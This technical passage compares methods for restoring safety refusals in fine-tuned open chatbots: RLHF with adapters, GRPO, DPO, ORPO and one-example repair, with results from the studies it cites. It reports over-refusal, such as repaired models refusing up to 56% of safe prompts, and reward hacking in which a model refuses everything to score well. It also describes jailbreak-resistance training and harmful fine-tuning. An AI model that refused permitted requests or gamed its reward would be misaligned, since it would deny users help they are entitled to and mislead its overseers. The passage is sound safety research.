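Both columns leave out the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results kept to compute gradients, and for generation. While a model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers per layer for every word so far to avoid recomputing them. A model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B (32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, at 2 bytes per number) needs 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB, per word. Writing 64 answers of 1,000 words at once would take about 34 GB, more than twice the size of the base. Many newer models share some of these lists and need less memory. An owner short of memory can also generate fewer answers at a time, but the run will be slower.

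### Measured effects and savings

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran an early controlled test of RLHF with adapters, reported in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They trained PaLM 2 models on several tasks, including giving harmless answers to prompts that people had written to provoke harmful ones. They compared full RLHF with a version that trained only LoRA adapters for the reward model, the policy and the value model. Every policy on a given task learned from the same reward model, so differences in the reward could not affect the comparison. A larger PaLM 2 model judged whether each answer was harmless.

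The largest of the three models gave harmless answers 75.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning alone. Full RLHF raised this to 96.6%, and RLHF with rank-1 adapters raised it to 98.2%. The smaller models improved at least as much. The smallest went from 66.7% to 96.6% with both full RLHF and rank-16 adapters.

The rank-1 adapter's lead over full training is probably noise, since scores on the largest model showed no trend across ranks 4, 8 and 16 (96.7%, 97.7% and 96.4%). Adapters lost nothing measurable on this task, but the experiment is less informative about how usable the models were. Sidahmed and colleagues trained the reward model only on harmlessness comparisons and checked the policies only for harmlessness, so they would not have detected over-refusal.

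Training under 0.1% of the parameters saved less memory than one might expect. Training the reward model took 43 to 74% of the usual peak memory, and the reinforcement learning stage took 73 to 80%. Adapters remove the gradients and optimiser state of the trained networks, but the frozen weights still take up memory, and activations and generation need almost as much as before. By the arithmetic above, even four separate frozen copies with adapters would need less than a quarter of 252 GB. So most of the peak memory in the Google runs probably went to activations and generated text, unless the full-sized runs used an optimiser that needs less memory than Adam. Sidahmed and colleagues note that the savings depend on text length and hardware.

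Adapters also gave only a modest gain in speed, making reinforcement learning on the harmlessness task 1.3 times as fast. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, includes a calculation that helps explain this. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full training takes about N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last N² with 6NR, where R is the rank. At N = 4,096 and R = 16, the total is 67% of that for full training. Adapters save no computation while the model writes its answers, because that step involves no gradients.

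On open models, the change in hardware can matter more than one would expect from these percentages. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran PPO with rank-8 adapters on LLaMA 7B. They needed two A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, while the standard software, AlpacaFarm, needed eight. They put the policy and value model on one GPU and the reward and reference models on the other, without sharing a base between the models. Training took about 10 hours, which would cost about $40 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

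A panel of language models preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time. The published AlpacaFarm model, which its developers had trained in full, won 46.7%, and the supervised model that both started from won 37.0%. The comparison with AlpacaFarm isn't quite fair, because the adapter run was about two and a half times as long and Sun and colleagues could not afford a full-sized run. They did not measure safety, but they found that PPO made answers less factual and that LoRA largely prevented this, which matters to anyone repairing a medical chatbot.

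The scaling constant α in the LoRA formula was 64 in these runs. Leaving it at the software's default of 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points, so an owner who gets a weak first result should check the settings before rejecting the method.

### Why a small adapter is enough

A rank-1 adapter can match full RLHF, even though the supervised runs in the QLoRA experiments needed adapters on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the training signal carries in reinforcement learning. PPO and similar algorithms get a single reward for a whole answer, which carries about one bit if the answer is simply good or bad, whereas supervised fine-tuning learns from every word of an example answer.

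In one of the lab's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Those 320,000 attempts provide at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters and, at the roughly 2 bits per parameter that earlier research found networks can store, could hold about 6 million bits. In the experiments, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full training. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work with free software, reports the same result on a 3-billion-parameter model and recommends ranks of 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning.

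All these runs used mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers, which a program can check. The argument about information should also apply to safety, since it depends only on how many rewards the model receives. A safety run with 1,600 prompts, six answers per prompt and two passes yields 19,200 rewards. Even if each reward were a detailed grade carrying several bits, the total would be far below the capacity of a rank-1 adapter.

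Adapter placement matters more than rank. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less well than adapters on the other large matrices, even with the same number of parameters. Sidahmed et al. and Sun et al. both used only the attention matrices, so their results may understate what adapters can do. The lab also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, so an owner who copies the rate from a full-training recipe will train too slowly.

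### When every answer earns the same reward

PPO's value model is a nuisance to train. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many early projects built on PPO, and later ones showed that simpler algorithms work without a value model and need fewer GPUs. The best known of these is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them and computes each advantage as

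Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group's average reward. Dropping the value model saves little weight storage when training adapters, since its adapter took only 0.64 GB in the table above. GRPO is still simpler and avoids running and training a value model.

GRPO cannot teach a model to refuse a harmful request when all of its sampled answers are harmful, which is most likely on the requests where the model is least safe. Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to a harmful request, as in the example settings of Hugging Face's guide, and a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer 0. If two of the eight are refusals, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each refusal then has an advantage of 1.73 and each harmful answer −0.58, so the update favours refusing. If all eight are harmful, every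 reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

Chen and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers. If the model refuses with probability p each time and writes G answers, it is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers per group, a model that refuses half the time produces a mixed group 99% of the time. This falls to 57% at a refusal rate of 10%, 7.7% at 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. GRPO should therefore have enough mixed groups to learn from if a chatbot has lost only some of its refusals, but it may have almost none if the chatbot never had safety training.

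In Chen and colleagues' own runs on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. As training went on, unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more varied but hardly less frequent. The researchers attribute the variety to an entropy bonus, a common addition that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. When the advantages vanish, only the bonus and the KL penalty still act on the policy, and neither favours refusing. PPO does not have quite the same problem, because its value model can predict a higher reward than the eight answers received. But PPO also cannot reinforce a refusal that the model never writes.

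One remedy is to supply the missing refusals. Chen and colleagues wrote safe answers to the harmful prompts and added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving those answers a high probability. On Qwen3 4B, plain GRPO lowered the harmful-response rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, only from 38.2% to 32.6%. Their complete method, which also treats harmful and harmless prompts differently, lowered it to 3.2%. The added term is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement can't all be credited to reinforcement learning.

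Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, met the same problem with adapters on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wanted the model to resist jailbreaks and trained it on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 disguised versions that had got past its refusals. Their reward was

- 0 if the model complied
- 0.55 + 0.45Q if it refused, where Q is a judge's rating of the refusal between 0 and 1

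The rating lets GRPO distinguish a good refusal from a curt one when all the answers are refusals, but it does not help when all the answers comply, as they usually did for the disguised requests.

Even so, GRPO with a rank-16 adapter raised the refusal rate on the disguised requests from 0% to 48%. The model must have refused occasionally during sampling, since otherwise there would have been no refusals to reinforce. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers from the resulting model with more randomness and kept the best refusal for each request. Where the model never refused, another language model wrote a refusal. They fine-tuned the chatbot on these refusals together with ordinary helpful answers. The reinforcement learning thus mainly produced examples for supervised training.

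The whole procedure ran on one 48 GB GPU with the base model in 4 bits. The average StrongREJECT score across five kinds of jailbreak fell from 0.479 to 0.272. On plain harmful requests from another benchmark, the repaired model gave no harmful answers. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it refused 56% of the safe prompts in XSTest, most often those about games, fiction or figures of speech. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. These results reflect both training stages, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the reinforcement learning.

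### The cost and quality of feedback

In RLHF, computing often costs less than collecting preference data. Sidahmed and colleagues used Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contain 42,000 comparisons. Anthropic collected them by paying people to provoke a 52-billion-parameter model and pick the less harmful of two answers. If each comparison took a minute and workers were paid $20 an hour, a new set of that size would cost $14,000, or 350 times the estimate above for Sun and colleagues' GPU time.

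A small owner would use public data instead. Anthropic has released its comparisons, along with 44,000 more on helpfulness. The answers in them come from an older model with its own style, so a reward model trained on them may misjudge the clinic's chatbot, whose answers are longer or full of medical terms. Even on data of the same kind, the best reward model of Sidahmed and colleagues, a rank-8 adapter on the largest base, matched the human choice only 79.1% of the time. Full training of the same base reached 76.6%. Some of the disagreement surely comes from careless or debatable labelling, but the policy still learns from those errors.

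Another way to save money is to use a model to give the feedback. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method from 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model applies them in place of human labels for harmful answers. According to the overview in *RISA* (2026), the model first criticises and revises its own answers, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions before reinforcement learning. More simply, the clinic could have a judge model score each answer as safe or unsafe, much as the evaluations do.

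The cheapest feedback of all comes from an existing content filter. *InvThink* (2025) uses GRPO with the reward

1 − (highest risk score from OpenAI's moderation filter)

Using a filter as the reward requires no labels and no reward model. But OpenAI's filter missed most of the harmful answers in the tests of Qi and colleagues. With a reward like that, many harmful answers would score almost as well as refusals, and GRPO would get little training signal. The filter may have improved since, and *InvThink* uses supervised fine-tuning on safety examples before reinforcement learning, so its results don't depend on the filter alone. An owner should still compare a filter with a better judge on a few hundred answers before using it as a reward.

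Training against any imperfect reward eventually makes the model's answers worse, because the policy learns to score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. In safety training, the simplest way to score well this way is to refuse every request. A reward for harmlessness alone does not penalise such refusals, and the KL penalty probably does little to prevent them. The experiments on damaged refusals showed that the first word or two of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses, so a policy can become far too cautious without moving very far from its reference.

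Low-rank adapters also limit drift, so some researchers leave out the KL penalty. Sun and colleagues got a win rate of 48.2% without it, slightly above the 47.5% with it. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues tested the same idea on mathematics in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026), using models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. When they trained all of a Gemma model's weights without the penalty, its reward collapsed to zero, while a rank-16 adapter did equally well with and without it. Skipping the reference calculations the penalty requires shortened training by 5 to 11% on average, judging by their listed running times. Since the saving is small and there was no safety test, a repair should probably keep the penalty, at least on harmless prompts.

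Including harmless prompts in the training set is a more direct protection. One version of the *InvThink* reward subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a prompt that a judge considers safe. Safe RLHF, another method that *RISA* describes, trains a reward model on comparisons for helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons for harmlessness. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the cost below a limit. This handles the conflict between the two goals more cleanly but needs two kinds of label instead of one, and an extra model. Markasserithodi and colleagues left harmless prompts out of their GRPO stage because they expected the frozen weights to preserve helpfulness. Given the XSTest result, that was probably too optimistic.

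### How close the evidence comes to a damaged chatbot

No published study seems to have used reinforcement learning from feedback to repair a chatbot that stopped refusing some harmful requests after adapter training on harmless data, and then measured both its safety and the skill it had learned from that training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) repairs similar damage in versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 that LoRA, QLoRA and other methods had made unsafe, and the training data come from the Safe RLHF project. But the repairs use supervised fine-tuning and preference-pair methods such as DPO, not reinforcement learning.

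Sidahmed and colleagues' experiment is the closest in method, but it started from a model with only supervised fine-tuning. That model resembles Guanaco more than the clinic's chatbot, which once had safety training. A damaged chatbot should be the easier case if it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because it will then refuse often enough for the reward to reinforce refusals. The *CHASE* experiment used an open model and a single GPU, but the model's safety training was intact and the model needed protection against jailbreaks.

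The best available measurements of the effect on open models with weak refusals come from Chen and colleagues, who tested two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on reasoning examples, and both answered more than half of the HarmBench requests. The table shows the effect of plain GRPO with a safe-or-unsafe reward. Over-refusal is the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused, and reasoning is the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

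| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 57.0% | 1.2% | 69.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, after GRPO | 31.9% | 6.4% | 67.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| 8 billion parameters, after GRPO | 18.8% | 25.6% | 63.3% |

GRPO lowered the harmful-response rate in both models, but both rates stayed well above zero. The model that became safer also refused more of the harmless prompts, rejecting a quarter of them. A clinic whose patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and bleeding might prefer the model as it was before GRPO.

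## Training on preference pairs without reinforcement learning

Because RLHF trains a model on its own answers, it can't teach the model to refuse a request that the model always answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) instead trains on a fixed set of pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. If the better answer is a refusal, the model trains on it even if it would never have written one.

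### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For any reward r, the best policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are too many possible answers to compute Z(x) in practice.

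Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the rest into that loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

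As before, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. The policy now also serves as the reward model, and ordinary gradient descent can train it directly.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the clinic's chatbot is partway through training on one pair. The log ratio is +2 for the safe answer, which is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. It is −3 for the unsafe answer, which is now about a twentieth as probable as under that model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

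Each update makes y₁ more probable and y₂ less probable, weighted by σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 for the pair above, and 0.007 once the log ratios are 50 apart, so pairs the model already ranks correctly soon have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's text could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios. Log ratios of −2 for the safe answer and −7 for the unsafe one also give a loss of 0.47, although the safe answer is then less probable than before training. The loss can therefore fall without the model becoming more likely to refuse.

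### Which costs disappear and which remain

DPO needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training. In the 7-billion-parameter example with adapters on one shared base, omitting the two extra models only reduces weight storage from 15.4 GB to 14.6 GB. DPO saves more by avoiding the memory and time that RLHF uses to generate answers.

Training still uses the reference model, which again takes no extra memory with adapters. The program runs both answers through both models, for four passes per pair. Since the pairs never change, it can compute the reference probabilities once, before training, and store them.

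This training still needs preference pairs. Labelling 1,000 new ones would cost about $330 at the rate assumed for RLHF, but an owner can also generate them automatically. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) takes the preferred answer from a safer version of a model and the rejected answer from the original. The clinic could likewise take preferred answers from the chat model it started from, which would serve as the safer version, and rejected answers from its own tuned chatbot.

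Despite these savings, DPO can still take hours. *EnchTable* (2025) compared several repair methods and reported 2.6 hours for DPO with LoRA and 5.0 hours with full updates. The LoRA run was less effective, leaving unsafe rates of 38% to 66% on four sets of harmful requests, compared with 21% to 33% after full DPO.

### ORPO

A simpler option is to fine-tune the model on only the preferred answers, but this can make the rejected answers more probable too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this in *ORPO* when they trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparisons. The two answers in a pair share much of their topic and style, and the imitation loss has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected one.

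Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a preference term to the imitation loss:

loss = −log P(y₁|x) − λ log σ(log(odds(y₁)/odds(y₂)))

P is the answer's average probability per word (a geometric mean), and the odds are P/(1 − P). The constant λ sets the weight of the preference term. ORPO uses no reference model, so it needs two passes per pair instead of four.

Suppose P is 0.5 for a refusal and 0.2 for a harmful answer. The odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and σ(log 4) is 0.8. The preference term is 0.22 before weighting, and the imitation term is 0.69. Hong and colleagues used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the preference term adds only 0.02 to the loss, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and only mildly discourages the rejected one.

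### A comparison of 144 repairs

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Rui Zhang and colleagues tested DPO and ORPO as repairs, each with rank-16 LoRA adapters, and compared them with four kinds of supervised fine-tuning: LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3. AdaLoRA gives a higher rank to the matrices that matter most, and IA3 trains only vectors that scale signals inside the network.

The repairs started from six versions each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. Each model's six versions had been fine-tuned on harmful data, each with a different one of the six methods. This had left most of the Llama versions badly damaged and most of the Gemma versions nearly intact. Zhang and colleagues applied every repair method to every version with each of two preference datasets, for a total of 144 repairs. One dataset had 950 pairs from the Safe RLHF project in 19 categories of harm, and the other had 500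 pairs from Anthropic's comparisons in 10 categories. DPO used the damaged model as its reference.

They tested the models on 1,900 harmful questions from four benchmarks and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judge models classified it as unsafe. These majority verdicts matched human labels for 84% of 200 answers.

The table shows the harmful-response rates for Llama with the Safe RLHF pairs. The rates after repair are the starting rates plus the reported changes, which are rounded to whole points. The last column shows the effect of DPO on average capability across MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

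| Damaged with | Before repair | After LoRA | After ORPO | After DPO | Capability change with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74% | 43% | 42% | 74% | −11.9 points |
| QLoRA | 68% | 42% | 40% | 70% | −4.0 points |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 41% | 41% | 0% | −9.9 points |
| IA3 | 52% | 43% | 37% | 0% | −8.5 points |
| DPO | 41% | 46% | 39% | 4% | −4.3 points |
| ORPO | 76% | 42% | 38% | 0% | −8.7 points |

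DPO had the best result in four of the six cases, with rates far below the original Llama's 35%. It did not improve safety in the other two, the models damaged with LoRA and QLoRA, which are the methods that people with small budgets mostly use. The LoRA-damaged model also lost 11.9 points of capability.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain these failures. The two models were also the only damaged Llamas that had already lost much capability, averaging about 68 compared with 76 to 78 for the rest. Perhaps their weights had moved too far for DPO's small updates to correct. The preference methods used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for supervised fine-tuning. The low rate can't be the whole reason, though, because ORPO used the same rate and still brought both models down to about 41%.

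Across the six Llama versions, DPO lowered capability by an average of 7.9 points, ORPO by 5.5 and LoRA by 2.5. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 problems. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but DPO's drop is too large to dismiss as noise from a small test.

The repairs were generally weaker with Anthropic's pairs. DPO still lowered the rate for the AdaLoRA-damaged Llama from 76% to 7%, but it left the ORPO-damaged one at about 65%, compared with 0% using Safe RLHF pairs. Repair with ORPO made five of the six Llama versions less safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size and broader coverage of the Safe RLHF set, although the two sets also differ in who wrote the answers and how people compared them.

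Some repairs made Gemma less safe. Four of its six versions answered only 2% to 11% of the harmful questions before any repair. ORPO with the Safe RLHF pairs raised these rates to between 41% and 43%, and LoRA and QLoRA raised them too. DPO lowered them by two or three percentage points. A model that still refuses well may be better left alone, which is a reason to measure its harmful-response rate before repairing it.

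DPO was the slowest method, but even the longest repairs took at most about an hour. ORPO took only slightly longer than supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues left out RLHF because of its computing needs and the cost of collecting human feedback, so their study can't show whether DPO loses anything by avoiding reinforcement learning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) offers a partial comparison, though not on damaged models. On one set of unfamiliar prompts, DPO scored about 0.91 for safety and PPO about 0.86.

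### Five rounds of damage and repair

Many people can modify an open model in turn, so Zhang and colleagues also put one Llama 3.1 model through five rounds of damage and repair. They used ORPO throughout and the Safe RLHF pairs for every repair. The first repair worked well, but over the following rounds the harmful-response rate rose after repair and fell after damage, so the gap between the two narrowed. The model's capability declined modestly.

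With Anthropic's pairs, the first repair lowered the rate only from 74% to 63%. Later rounds changed the rate little in either direction, and it settled at about 77%. The best results came from a third set of pairs, in which the preferred answers were explicit refusals of 390 harmful questions. Even with this set, the rate after repair rose over the rounds.

Zhang and colleagues merged the new adapter into the weights after each step, so each repair added to the earlier changes without removing any. An owner who keeps adapters separate can at least return to an earlier state before trying again. The experiment covers one model and one method, so it's unclear whether repeated DPO repairs would become less effective in the same way.

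### Whether comparing answers generalises better than imitating them

Zhang and colleagues think DPO repairs models better because it generalises better. In their account, the preferred answers in alignment datasets are so varied that a model trained to imitate them overfits to their wording. DPO only compares answers, so the model learns the underlying preference for safe ones.

Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest a simpler reason, which is that the models imitated the preferred answers well, and many of those answers were themselves harmful. A preferred answer in the Safe RLHF pairs only has to be less harmful than the rejected one. After ORPO training on these pairs, every Llama version ended at 37% to 42% and every Gemma version at 41% to 44%, even though their starting rates ranged from 2% to 80%. Running the three judge models on the preferred answers would be an easy way to test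 this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

Imitation seems to generalise well enough when the examples are good. ORPO worked best when the answers to imitate were clearly safe, as in the experiment with explicit refusals. Guo and colleagues also got rates of 0% from supervised training on ten safety examples.

DPO may do better with mediocre pairs because it can make the model less harmful than the preferred answers. If those answers are consistently a little less harmful than the rejected ones, the loss keeps falling as the model moves further in that direction. This would explain how DPO could reach 0% with data that left ORPO at about 40%.

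It would also explain a model that refuses too much, and Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) did, and found that DPO increased it. When the DPO pairs came from a standard method of selecting sampled answers, the model's safety score reached 100%, but its accuracy on an over-refusal test dropped to as low as 51.8%. More carefully prepared pairs raised the share of safe responses on one benchmark from 86.0% to 94.2%, but accuracy on the over-refusal test still fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. Some of the zeros in the table above may also have come with more over-refusal.

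Other research gives little support to the idea that DPO generalises better overall. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that DPO itself overfits severely in safety training. They trace this to models learning the preferred and rejected answers unequally, and their version adjusts the strength of training on each. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in DPO's gradient. Its weight shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, which makes it hard to keep raising the probability of a refusal, and the loss does not penalise answers outside the pair.

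The second weakness could make a repair fail. Suppose a chatbot gives its usual harmful answer to a request 99% of the time, while the refusal and the harmful answer in the training pair each have a probability of 0.01%. DPO can widen the gap between these two probabilities, and so lower the loss, by making the pair's harmful answer a hundred times less likely. Users would still get the usual harmful answer. Using the chatbot's own harmful answers as the rejected ones should reduce this risk.

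*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three attempts at DPO on Portuguese models with 1.7 billion parameters. After each attempt, the model still complied with harmful requests. In one, the training measure of how well the model separated preferred from rejected answers reached its maximum of 1.0, but the text the model generated did not change. Supervised training on refusals with LoRA then worked. On 218 harmful test prompts, the lower end of the confidence interval for the final model's safety was 94.1%. The models were small, and the first attempt used pairs that the model had not written, so larger chatbots may respond better to DPO.

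*Patching LLM Like Software* comes closest to supporting Zhang and colleagues. It reports that supervised fine-tuning alone gave fluent text but limited gains in safety, while DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO gave both fluent text and better safety. For an owner who can do two short runs, this is probably a better plan than DPO alone, because supervised training first makes refusals common enough for DPO to reinforce.

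### Choosing the pairs

DPO can also weaken refusals if the pairs reward something other than safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The models' refusal rates on harmful prompts fell by 6.8 to 9.1 percentage points on average, depending on what the models had seen late in pretraining. A clinic that trained its chatbot on general chat preferences to make it more pleasant could undo part of an earlier safety repair.

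The effect on harmless prompts varies just as much. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model fine-tuned on refusals in Hausa refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), one Llama model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones after DPO. Another, from a run with a different ordering label, did worse on both, refusing 74.8% of harmless prompts and 89.3% of harmful ones.

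As in RLHF, an owner can limit over-refusal by adding preference pairs for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a needless refusal as the rejected one.

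## Repair with a few examples of refusal

Guo and colleagues restored refusals by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on ten harmful requests paired with refusals. This is the simplest way to repair a model by training, because it needs no reward model, reference model or rejected answers, and each example takes one forward and one backward pass.

For a request x and a refusal made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard loss:

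loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the next word of the refusal. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives "Sorry" a probability of 2% as the first word, but gives each of the next nine words 80% after that. The first word adds 3.9 to the loss, and the other nine add a total of 2.0. Two-thirds of the loss comes from the first word, which is also where damaged models go wrong.

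*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses QLoRA with rank-16 adapters. The training set has 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals in rotation, and 80 ordinary instructions with answers from GPT-4o, presumably included to keep the model from refusing everything. Training makes three passes over the data in batches of eight, for a total of 60 weight updates.

### Safety examples mixed into instruction tuning

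Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, that a small amount of safety data can make a model much safer. They fine-tuned the LLaMA 7B base model on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, using rank-4 LoRA adapters and two GPUs. The harmful requests in these examples came from questions that people hired by Anthropic had used to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers, most of them refusals.

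Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Bianchi and colleagues estimate that safety examples need to make up about 3% of the training data. General benchmark scores hardly changed, but with 2,000 safety examples the model was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that look dangerous.

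Training a model to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", protected it less well against harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", than training it to refuse instructions did. A set of refusals should therefore include both.

Guanaco gave only 24 unsafe answers out of 50, although its makers had not trained it for safety. Bianchi and colleagues infer that its training conversations included some safety data. So a chatbot trained only for helpfulness may have learned a few refusals by accident, which would make it easier to repair than a model that had learned none.

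These experiments mixed the safety data into the original fine-tuning. An owner who kept the training data could do the same, but would have to repeat the whole fine-tuning.

### Choosing a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Jiawen Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired the safety alignment of already fine-tuned models with one example. They designed the repair for a company that fine-tunes models for customers and so has both the aligned original and the tuned version. They chose the example from 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by the original Llama 2 7B Chat.

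They chose the example by a two-level optimisation, in which one problem contains another. The inner problem is to train the tuned model on a candidate, which gives a repaired model. The outer problem is to find the candidate whose repaired model has the lowest value of

KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(tuned ‖ repaired) on task prompts

The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small if it still performs its task as the tuned model does. The full formula's third term, a penalty on the selection weights, is constant when the method selects exactly one example.

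Trying all 256 candidates would take about 5 GPU-hours at the speed given below. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues instead use a known shortcut that turns the inner problem into a penalty in the outer one, so they can solve both together using ordinary gradients.

In the example the search selected, the user asks how to bypass system security checks. The answer is two sentences, a short refusal and an instruction to follow security guidelines. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues used this example for all their main experiments, so an owner can reuse it without repeating the search. They trained for ten passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With only one example, that makes ten weight updates. They do not say whether the updates changed all the weights or only an adapter, so anyone using the recipe with LoRA may need a higher learning rate.

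A poorly chosen example made the repair less effective, but it still prevented most harmful answers. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Repairing it with a refusal to write malware lowered the rate to 16.4%, and using a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%. Three refusals of vaguer requests, including the best-performing example, each lowered it to between 0% and 0.3%.

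### Results after harmful and harmless fine-tuning

The table shows harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning and after the one-example repair. A HarmBench classifier judged the answers. The SQL task is to write database queries, and SAMSum is a set of conversations to summarise.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
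| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| SQL | 18.5% → 0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% → 0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| SAMSum | 30.9% → 0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| SQL and 100 harmful examples | 96.7% → 0% | 98.2% → 17.0% | 99.4% → 10.3% |

After the repair, every model answered harmful requests slightly less often than it originally had. Llama answered none, but Mistral and Qwen, which were never very safe, still answered a tenth or more in most cases. One example of refusal seems to restore a model's original safety and add little more.

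The repair barely affected the skills the models had learned from fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama's scores stayed at 98.3 on SQL, 84.9 on GSM8K and 71.3 on SAMSum when it was repaired. Mistral and Qwen lost at most 0.3 points on any of the three.

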